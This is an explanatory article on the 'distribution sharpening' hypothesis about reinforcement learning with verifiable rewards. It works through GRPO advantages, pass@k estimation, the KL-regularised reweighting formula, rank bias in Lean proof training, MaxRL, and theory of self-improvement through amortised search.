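# Distribution sharpening as a model of what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained language model

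## The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already say

Distribution sharpening is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to give good answers it could already give occasionally, and adds little that was out of its reach before. On the rival view, reinforcement learning can teach a language model new things, much as game-playing programs trained this way found strategies that no human had shown them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate fundamental and unresolved, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, treats it as central. The debate remains unresolved partly because researchers use "sharpening" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

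### From base model to trained model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model therefore assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as this map from prompts to distributions. In reinforcement learning, such a map is usually called a "policy".

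The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, so it may already have had training beyond pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses purely pretrained models for mathematics, but instruction-tuned ones for code and images. The main comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small model that had already learned from a much larger model's written-out reasoning. The claim that reinforcement learning added nothing to the base model is weaker for that model than for a purely pretrained one.

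Reinforcement learning needs a score, or reward. An outcome reward scores only the finished response, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training models after pretraining, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a program computes the reward, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or checking that the response meets a stated constraint. Earlier practice relied on a second neural network that estimated how much people would like a response.

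Most RLVR uses a policy gradient method. The model generates several responses to a prompt, the checker scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The sharpening hypothesis is intuitive in large part because all the training examples come from the model itself, so training seems to select among responses the model can already produce rather than teach it new ones.

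The best-known policy gradient method for reasoning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and gives each an "advantage". This is the response's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, the average reward is 0.25, the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that with an outcome reward, every step of a response receives the same advantage, whether the step was good or bad. It also notes that if all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process rewards, in which a separate model scores each step, and these did better than outcome rewards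 in its comparison.

### Where the idea came from

One source of this claim is the elicitation account of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after most of its pretraining. Interconnects' newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. Its main evidence is that a few thousand prompts of reinforcement learning can raise mathematics scores further than supervised training on millions of worked examples, which would be odd if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch. The essay traces the idea to an earlier paper, LIMA, whose "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and later picks up mostly format and style. The essay rejects the word "superficial" because the behaviour that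 reinforcement learning brings out includes long chains of reasoning. It also grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is new. This difficulty affects the whole debate, since outsiders rarely know what a model saw in pretraining.

The term "sharpening" comes from work on self-training. Several groups had found that language models improve when they train on their own filtered outputs, with no outside feedback. Huang and colleagues found this puzzling because processing a model's own outputs cannot create information that the model lacked. They reason that if performance still rises, the model must already have held knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. They call bringing out this knowledge sharpening.

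Early measurements of reinforcement learning mostly supported this claim. *DeepSeekMath* found that training made the majority answer among K samples correct more often but did not improve the chance that at least one of the K was correct. It took this as evidence that training raises the probability of correct responses that were already among the most likely. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) concluded that its models failed to explore much beyond the solutions they had already learned from supervised fine-tuning. Yet in the same study, reinforcement learning raised both single-answer accuracy and the chance of at least one correct answer in 96 attempts. A strict proponent of sharpening can fairly reply that 96 attempts were too few, but the claim then depends on how many attempts are enough.

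### Three claims under one name

In a simplified example, a base model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" can produce only four responses. The correct answer is 408, but the most likely response contains an error in the tens column.

| Answer | Base model | Reward reweighting (correct answer × 7) | Likelihood sharpening (probabilities squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
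| 408 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 308 (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 407 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Reward reweighting multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with an external reward, then rescales them to sum to one. In the general formula this factor is an exponential, but this example uses a factor of seven for the correct answer. The correct answer becomes the most likely, with probability 0.75, because the reward adds information from outside the model about which answer is correct.

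Likelihood sharpening has no such help and shifts probability toward the responses that are already most likely under the base model. A standard method is to raise every probability to a power above one and rescale, which gives what *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and related work call the power distribution. Squaring the toy probabilities makes the wrong answer, 418, more likely and cuts the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.25. Higher powers lower it further, and in the limit the model answers 418 every time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives the same tendency for training that uses the model's own probabilities as the reward, where responses that start out likely become more likely whether or not they are correct.

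*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the case where likelihood sharpening helps. The correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer, but the wrong answers together hold more probability. If the toy probabilities are changed to 0.40 for the correct answer and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 for the wrong ones, an ordinary sample is wrong 60% of the time, and squaring raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.56. Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the model's most likely response to the problem is a good one, which sharpening can't change.

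An older experiment shows how much the two operations can differ in practice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a version of Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of them. When they drew 100 samples per problem and kept one that passed the unit tests, an external check, they solved 77.5%. When they kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a check internal to the model, they solved 44.5%. Choosing by the total log-probability of the response, which is the quantity that likelihood sharpening maximises, could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Response length may explain this, since Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, found in their own experiments that the likeliest responses tend to be short. They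 are also among the few to state both operations in one framework, where only the reward and the reference distribution differ, so that an experiment can distinguish them.

The remaining claim is that a base model, given many attempts, can solve every problem that its trained version solves. This claim concerns measured results and leaves the mechanism open. Yue and colleagues made it the best-known form of the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues report the clearest example. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96% in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts per puzzle.

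The measured claim does not follow even if training is just reward reweighting. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 samples, and reweighting multiplies the probability of the correct responses by 1,000 before rescaling. The success rate becomes about 9%. Anyone who draws 100 samples from each model will almost certainly see the base model fail and the reweighted model succeed. At that budget, reweighting alone lets the trained model solve a problem that its base model does not.

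### Why the claim needs a sampling budget

Why mention a budget at all? Why not just claim that training never yields a response the base model could not have produced? Because that claim is true and empty. A language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with a function, the softmax, whose output is never exactly zero. As Wu and colleagues note, every finite response therefore has some probability. The literal support of a distribution is the set of responses with probability above zero, and for an ordinary language model that set contains every possible response, including a correct proof of any provable theorem and all the incorrect ones. (Many samplers discard the least likely tokens, which does create true zeros, but these come from a setting of the sampler.)

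*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* sets out a sceptical argument that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve, because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. The same premise holds for supervised training on new textbooks and for pretraining itself, since even a network with random parameters gives every token some probability. The argument would therefore also imply that no language model has ever learned anything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

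Every serious version of the claim therefore concerns effective support, meaning the responses a model produces, or the problems it solves, within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues call the problem-level version "empirical support", which is the set of problems on which at least one of n sampled responses passes the checker. If a model solves a problem with probability s per sample, the problem enters the set with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10% for 100 samples, 63% for 1,000, and nearly certain for 8,192. A problem's absence from the set does not show that the model cannot solve it, because even after 8,192 samples without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about one in 2,700.

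With a very large sampling budget, a model can reach the correct answer by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the correct one within 8,192 tries more than 99.9% of the time. Success at such budgets is evidence that a model can solve a problem only if its reasoning is also sound, or if the checker is hard to pass by luck, as a good suite of unit tests is.

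Whether a change counts as new can depend on the sampling budget. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) compared base and trained models token by token, at the positions where their predictions differed most. In 89.3% to 99.4% of those positions, the trained model's top choice was already among the base model's top three, which looks like sharpening. But after RLVR on instruction-following tasks, the opening token the trained model favoured on AIME problems had a median rank of 14.5 in one base model and 18 in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. A token with a probability of 0.4% appears about four times in a thousand samples, so it would count as nearly new with a budget of ten samples but as already present with a budget of a thousand.

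The standard measure of effective support is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen and colleagues gave the estimator that nearly everyone now uses. Draw n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct response. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3 there are 120 possible selections, of which 56 contain only wrong responses, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and for k above one it comes out too low on average. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

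Pass@k also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. A comparison between a base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning therefore has to use the same settings for both or tune them for each.

### What depends on the answer

If the measured claim holds, a developer, or an outside evaluator with enough access, could sample the base model a few thousand times on a task, check the results, and get a rough upper limit on what reinforcement learning will later make reliable. Mittal and colleagues argue that if the gains come mainly from sharpening, better sampling from existing models could deliver much of them, and progress from this kind of training would level off at a point that pretraining sets. Hardly anyone disputes that pretraining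 limits reinforcement learning to some degree. Wu and colleagues, for example, think it unlikely that RLVR could draw advanced reasoning out of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

The stronger form of the claim is the one that matters in practice. If training can make a model perform far better than its base model does in thousands of attempts, then an evaluator who sees the base model fail at a dangerous task learns much less about the finished system than the sharpening hypothesis would suggest.

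## The exact reweighting formula, and what sampled training does instead

Reward reweighting, the operation that multiplied the correct answer by seven in the 17 × 24 example, has an exact form. It is the solution to a training objective that combines reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This form lets us settle several questions about sharpening by arithmetic. It also implies that training with a 0/1 reward never lowers the success rate on any problem, so a trained model should match or beat its base model at every number of attempts. In practice, trained models often do worse than their base models at some numbers of attempts, in large part because of how training draws its samples.

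### Deriving the formula

The price is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π_base(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the probability under the trained policy. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_base) is the average of log(π/π_base) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For each prompt, the objective is

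J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where the coefficient β sets the price of one nat.

To find the best policy, put both terms under a single average. J is then the average, over responses drawn from π, of r − β log(π/π_base), where r is the reward. Since r equals β log e^(r/β), this is the same as −β log[π / (π_base · e^(r/β))]. The quantity in the inner brackets does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z, to get a proper distribution:

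π\*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective becomes J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for complete runs of an agent and notes that the result was known from earlier work that treats control as inference.

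Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made the reading in the title well known among people who train language models. The base model is the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. A 0/1 reward makes this concrete. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, because Z absorbs the constant, and the factor is then 1 for a correct answer and e^(−1/β) for a wrong one. Think of a slightly leaky checker that passes every correct answer and passes a wrong one with probability e^(−1/β). The optimum is the distribution of base-model responses that get through. As β shrinks the leak closes, and π\* approaches what anyone could get by sampling the base model and throwing away the wrong answers. (If the reward is the model's own log-likelihood, the same formula yields likelihood sharpening.)

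### What the formula does to a success rate

Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly with probability p. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β). Since every correct answer gets the same factor, one that was ten times as likely as another stays ten times as likely.

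At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer then optimises again, using the trained model as the new reference for the penalty.

| Base success rate | After one optimisation at β = 0.1 | After resetting the reference and repeating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | above 0.999999 |
| 0.000045 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.998 |

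With β = 0.1, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will solve it almost every time after one round. If it starts at once in a million tries, one round raises its success rate to only about 2%, but resetting the reference to the trained model and running a second round raises it to 99.8%. The second round only continues the reweighting. Two rounds at β = 0.1 are exactly equivalent to one round at β = 0.05, because the exponents add, and n rounds are equivalent to dividing β by n. Resets of this kind are used in practice, for instance in the long training recipe ProRL.

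The penalty stops the one-in-a-million problem in the first round because the full improvement costs more than it earns. Take any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers. On those answers, π_base equals p times the base model's distribution among correct answers alone, so the divergence splits in two:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = log(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π_base restricted to correct answers)

The last term cannot be negative, so a policy that always answers correctly must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the base model. It reaches that minimum only if it keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. For p = 0.01 the minimum is 4.6 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.46, less than the reward of 1. For p = 0.000001 it is 13.8 nats, a penalty of 1.38, which exceeds the reward. The minimum penalty equals the reward at p = e^(−1/β), about one in 22,000, where the optimal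 policy is right about half the time.

The penalty therefore limits only how far the odds can move from the current reference. It does not limit how far the policy can move over a series of resets, and the divergences a developer records in each round can badly understate the total. In the one-in-a-million case, the policy moves 0.19 nats in the first round and 3.8 nats in the second, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original base model, because KL divergences do not add up as distances do.

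With resets, reweighting alone can also produce a larger performance gap between a trained model and its base model. In the one-in-a-million case, 10,000 samples from the base model have a 1% chance of containing a correct answer, while after two rounds the trained model almost always succeeds on its first attempt.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted independently. A real network computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so changing one changes others, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may be unable to represent the ideal posterior. The derivation also assumes exact optimisation over every possible response, including those that training never samples. The formula applies the full factor of 22,000 even to a correct answer with probability one in a million, but a training run that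 draws 16 responses per prompt will almost certainly never sample that answer.

The remaining assumptions are that the reference is fixed and β is above zero. The formula divides by β, so it is undefined at β = 0, where the objective reduces to average reward. Every policy that always answers correctly is then equally good, whether it produces a hundred different solutions or only one. Korbak and colleagues argued that reward maximisation alone is the wrong objective for a language model because it gives no credit for variety, and if one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy always produces it. They cite degraded fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Their main concern was rewards for qualities such as inoffensive text, where a model that always gives the same reply is useless. Repetition is a smaller loss on a mathematics problem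 with one right answer.

Mittal and colleagues cite several recent training recipes that set β to zero, with better performance reported without the penalty, and several other large-scale recipes that keep it. When a model is trained without the penalty, the path of training, not the formula, determines which correct answers the model still produces.

### Elicitation and creation

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use the formula to sort claims about new abilities. They derive it differently, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, and then ask when reweighting fairly describes training. Their central concept is "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation. This is close to effective support but includes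 more kinds of budget. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour inside the set more reliable, and creation if it changes the set.

On this account, the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matters little. Supervised training can teach a student model solutions from a stronger model that the student would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what was already there. Li and Liu conclude that a fair test of reinforcement learning would compare it with supervised training on answers that a checker or a search procedure has selected. Comparing it with supervised training on ordinary demonstrations confuses the effect of the training method with the effect of where the answers came from.

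The formula also implies that elicitation can look like a leap. A rare correct answer becomes more likely than a common wrong one when the difference in their rewards, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their base probabilities. Near that threshold, a small change in β has a large effect. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability of a correct answer on the one-in-a-million problem from 2% to 99.8%. Scores on a benchmark full of such problems would jump suddenly, even though the mechanism had not changed.

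Li and Liu's next category, after rare but reachable answers, is behaviour that requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or repeated tool use. They argue that reweighting finished responses cannot by itself make ordinary sampling sustain such a chain. The way the model generates its attempts has to change, for example through search that preserves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that return information the model did not have. Their last category is behaviour to which the base model assigns no probability. No response strictly qualifies in an ordinary language model, and they treat this category as a limiting case.

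In their position paper, Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it. The idea is awkward to apply to the reset example. Each round only reweights a distribution, and the second starts from a model that already succeeds 2% of the time, so each round taken alone looks like elicitation or close to it. But measured against the original base model with a budget of 10,000 samples, the two rounds together make an inaccessible behaviour accessible, which is creation by Li and Liu's definition. The mechanism and the result can therefore get different labels, and a claim of elicitation or creation is hard to check unless it names both the starting model and the budget.

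### How a batch suppresses the answers it misses

Actual training samples a small group of responses for each prompt and adjusts the model on those, instead of optimising over all responses. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of this by sorting the responses to a prompt into "modes", each a class of responses that follow the same line of reasoning. Sharpening is moderate if no correct mode loses probability, and over-sharpening if any does. The paper proves that the exact optimum always gives moderate sharpening. Correct answers have an advantage at or above zero and wrong answers have one at or below zero, so no mode has a larger factor than the correct ones, and rescaling can't reduce the correct modes' probability.

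For a group of G samples in which mode i appears N_i times, with advantage A_i, they derive a different optimum:

π̂(i) = π_ref(i) · e^(N_i·A_i/(βG)) / Z′

where π_ref is the reference model and Z′ again makes the probabilities sum to one. A mode that no sample hit has N_i = 0, so its factor is 1 and its new probability is its old one divided by Z′. If Z′ exceeds 1, every mode that the group missed loses probability, whether it was correct or not.

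A model might answer a problem using a common correct method with probability 0.50, a rare correct method with probability 0.10 and a wrong method with probability 0.40. A group of eight samples misses the rare method 43% of the time. If such a group contains five copies of the common method and three wrong answers, GRPO assigns them advantages of +0.77 and −1.29 respectively. With β = 1, chosen to keep the changes small, Z′ is 1.16. At the optimum, the common method rises to 0.70, the wrong one falls to 0.21, and the rare correct method falls from 0.10 to 0.086. The overall success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.79, so a developer tracking only accuracy would not notice the loss. At β = 0.1, the same group would cut the rare method to 0.0016. Fan and colleagues stress that one gradient step moves in the same direction but goes only part of the way to this optimum.

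They show that Z′ always exceeds 1 when every correct mode in the group was more likely than every wrong one, which is roughly the case on problems the model already handles well. Easy problems therefore reduce variety the most, which would explain why several recipes benefit from filtering them out. *CoRPO* (2025) cites other researchers' finding that penalising wrong responses alone improved pass@k across the whole range of k, while reinforcing only correct responses reduced diversity. The formula accounts for this too. In the example, removing the reward for the common method but keeping the penalty on the wrong one gives a Z′ of 0.85. Both correct methods then become more likely by the same factor, and the rare one's probability rises to 0.118.

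Fan and colleagues attribute the bias to finite sampling, but their formula contains a bias that larger groups do not remove. The exponent depends on the fraction of the group that a mode fills. As the group grows, this fraction approaches the mode's probability, so the common method gets an exponent five times that of the rare one, whereas the exact formula would give both the same exponent. Even with unlimited samples, the rare method's probability would fall from 0.100 to 0.098. The average policy-gradient step has the same tendency when each response has its own adjustable score. A penalty that pulls the model toward the reference would in principle restore the proportions after enough steps, but there is no such penalty at β = 0.

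Their demonstration fits this. They trained a very small classifier with four labels (Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese) on inputs that represent a Persian cat, and rewarded it for answering either "Cat" or "Persian". Over 500 steps it came to give only one of the two correct labels, and which one depended on luck in the early samples. Larger groups delayed this collapse but didn't prevent it. The collapse was slowest with GRPO's normalised advantages and fastest with raw rewards, and optimisers with momentum generally made it worse.

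The other mechanism Fan and colleagues propose, semantic coupling, comes from shared parameters. An update on one problem also changes the model's answers to similar problems, so a mode that dominates on one problem becomes more likely on related ones, where it may displace other correct modes. To illustrate this, they trained the classifier only on Persian inputs. Its accuracy on Siamese inputs fell, and it fell faster when the two kinds of input were more alike. This is weaker evidence than the sampling experiment. "Siamese" earned no reward during training because it is the wrong answer for a Persian cat, so the classifier may simply have applied what it had correctly learned to inputs it could barely tell apart. Any learner with shared parameters does this, and it need not involve losing a valid alternative.

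Their main remedy multiplies the advantages of correct responses by the number of wrong responses in the group, so rare successes count for more. On the open model Qwen3-14B, it raised average pass@8 over six mathematics benchmarks to 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for the best competing method. The gain is modest, and eight attempts are too few to show whether training preserved or lost the rarest solutions.

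### Rare proofs under GRPO

A direct test of the formula needs many attempts and a checker that doesn't accept lucky guesses. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) met both conditions in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Their base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, had already learned from written proofs. They ran GRPO for one pass over about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly improved pass@1 through pass@16. The advantage then shrank, and with more attempts, up to 512, the trained model did worse than its base model.

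Exact reweighting cannot produce that crossing because it doesn't lower the success rate on any theorem. Average pass@k can fall only if the success rate falls on at least one theorem, so training must have made success less likely on some theorems.

He et al. traced the problem to rare proofs. For each of the first 800 training problems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the initial model, then counted how often training had raised the probability of correct proofs at each rank. The exact formula raises the probability of every correct proof of a theorem by the same factor, so this frequency should not depend on rank. Instead, training usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs and almost never that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias. The measure tracks exact strings, so an unusually worded proof can lose probability while a tidier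 version of the same argument gains it. But pass@k also fell at large sampling budgets, which shows that training lost more than unusual wording.

A simple calculation by He and colleagues shows why rare proofs matter so much at large sampling budgets. GRPO's clipping rule stops rewarding further increases in a response's probability once it has risen by about 20% within an update. If the model already proves a theorem half the time, a 20% rise in its success rate leaves pass@512 essentially at 1. The same rise from a success rate of one in 512 lifts pass@512 from 0.63 to 0.70, while adding only 0.0004 to pass@1. At large k, pass@k improves only through problems with success rates around 1/k, where correct samples are scarce.

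The KL penalty did not hold the rare proofs back. He et al. set β to 0.02, and for a 0/1 reward the formula would then allow the odds of success to grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. GRPO's normalised advantages spread correct and wrong answers further apart than 0/1 rewards do, which would loosen the limit even more. When they raised β to 0.1, the model kept its earlier variety and pass@k at large budgets stopped deteriorating, but it did not improve much over the base model, and the rarest correct proofs still did not become more likely.

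Two changes did help. One, the "unlikeliness reward", cuts the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the likeliest proof in the group, so that rare proofs earn relatively more. The other is to take several optimisation steps on each batch. The early steps bring the common proofs to the clipping limit, and after that only the rare ones can still rise. Over the single pass through the training theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707 of 9,600, default GRPO 7,860, and the version with both changes 8,065. In a larger run, the modified method raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard outside benchmark, the rise was only from 49.2% to 50.6%. The proofs were short, nearly all under 512 tokens, and He and colleagues note that long reasoning with planning and backtracking may behave differently.

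Rank bias therefore comes from the training recipe, and changing the reward can reverse it. It shows that the default recipe tends not to make rare solutions more likely, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general cannot do so.

### Giving hard prompts more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the objective. Standard reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward maximises the success rate p, averaged over prompts, so raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard prompt counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 on an easier one. Its method, MaxRL, is designed to maximise the average of log p instead, which is what ordinary supervised training maximises for the right answer. The improvement on the hard prompt raises log p by 0.69, while the improvement on the easier prompt raises it by 0.02.

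The logarithm has a useful expansion:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Maximising log p therefore means maximising an infinite series: pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. No finite group of samples can estimate the whole series, but the paper proves that N samples give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for its first N terms if one sums over the successful samples and divides by their number instead of by N. In code, a one-line change divides each response's advantage by the group's average reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The version used in practice covers N − 1 terms. More samples per prompt therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas in standard training they only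 reduce noise.

Each of these methods can be written as standard reinforcement learning with an extra weight on each prompt that depends only on its success rate:

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.50 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL with 16 terms | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO gives prompts the model almost always solves as much weight as those it almost never solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this contributes to the loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy prompts. That fits Fan and colleagues' analysis, in which the prompts the model answers confidently do the most to suppress missed answers. For any single prompt, all four objectives in the table push the model in the same direction and differ only in how strongly. The unlikeliness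 reward shifts weight between correct answers to the same prompt. MaxRL only shifts weight between prompts, so there is no reason to expect it to fix rank bias within a prompt.

MaxRL nonetheless does well on pass@k. One experiment trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GRPO and RLOO (a policy gradient method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group) reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them at around 30 passes, and kept its pass@k above the base model's for much of the run. Histograms of the success rate on each prompt show that GRPO and RLOO pushed these rates toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them broadly spread throughout training. Reweighting predicts the pile at 1,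 but exact reweighting can only raise a prompt's success rate, so it can't produce the growing pile at 0.

Overfitting from fifty passes over the same problems may contribute to the collapse, but a maze experiment suggests it is not the only cause. A tiny model trained with GRPO or RLOO on a million distinct mazes, with no repeats, still ended with almost no gap between pass@1 and pass@k, so further attempts at a failed maze rarely helped. At a more realistic scale, the paper's experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts and each tested on four benchmarks. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO version in seven of the eight comparisons, while GRPO showed the familiar decline at large k.

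Both methods used the same reward, checker and source of samples. When a trained model's pass@k curve drops below its base model's, the drop may therefore come from how the training recipe weights prompts, and a different weighting can remove most of it. This makes such curves weaker evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The result does not show that MaxRL solves problems the base model could never solve, because a prompt whose samples all fail contributes nothing to the update, whatever its weight.

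## Self-improvement without outside feedback

The training methods described so far all need a way to check which answers are right. The self-training that Huang and colleagues set out to explain has no such check, and by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information to the model. They argue that it instead reduces the computation needed to use knowledge the model already holds. One of their methods works only if the base model already produces the desired response reasonably often. Readers commonly take this to be a requirement of all such training, but another of their theorems shows that it can be avoided.

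### Why no new information is needed

The data-processing inequality limits how much information there is, but doesn't account for the work needed to use it. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. Someone who factors it can answer a question they couldn't answer before, even though they have created no information.

Computing the probability that a language model assigns to a given response is much easier than finding the likeliest response, because it only requires running the model over that response. Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, can miss the likeliest response. Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete response has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation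 has probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses this response, which is six times as likely as the one it returns.

Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their proof constructs a model whose early tokens are coin flips that assign each point of a network to one of two sides. The more links run between the two sides, the more likely the model is to produce a particular ending. Sampling from this model and computing a sample's probability are both easy. But the most likely response is the one with the most links between the sides, and finding that division is a classic NP-hard problem.

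Self-training does the search once, during training. A developer samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the ones the model rates highest, and trains the model on them. Afterwards a single sample can do what used to take many. Huang and colleagues call this amortisation. They say training can replace parallel work, such as drawing fifty responses and comparing them, but cite other research showing that it cannot in general replace serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before. A model that needs a long chain of reasoning to reach an answer may still need it after training.

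### What counts as a sharpened model

A self-reward is any score that comes from the model alone. It could be the model's verdict when a prompt asks it to grade a response. The theorems mostly use the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response:

r_self(x, y) = log π_base(y|x)

Let y\*(x) be the base model's most likely response to prompt x. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must produce the base model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

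In practice, any δ below one half may be enough. A response is never more likely than any of its prefixes, so if its probability is above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half, given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding then always finds the response.

Huang and colleagues define a "sample-and-evaluate" framework to measure how much sampling self-improvement requires. The learner draws n prompts, samples N responses to each from the base model, and receives the probability of each response. It has no access to the model's internals. The measure is the total number of responses, m = n × N, which makes it possible to prove limits that apply to every algorithm in the framework.

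### The coverage coefficient

The cost depends on how often the base model already produces its own favourite response. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y\*(x)|x)

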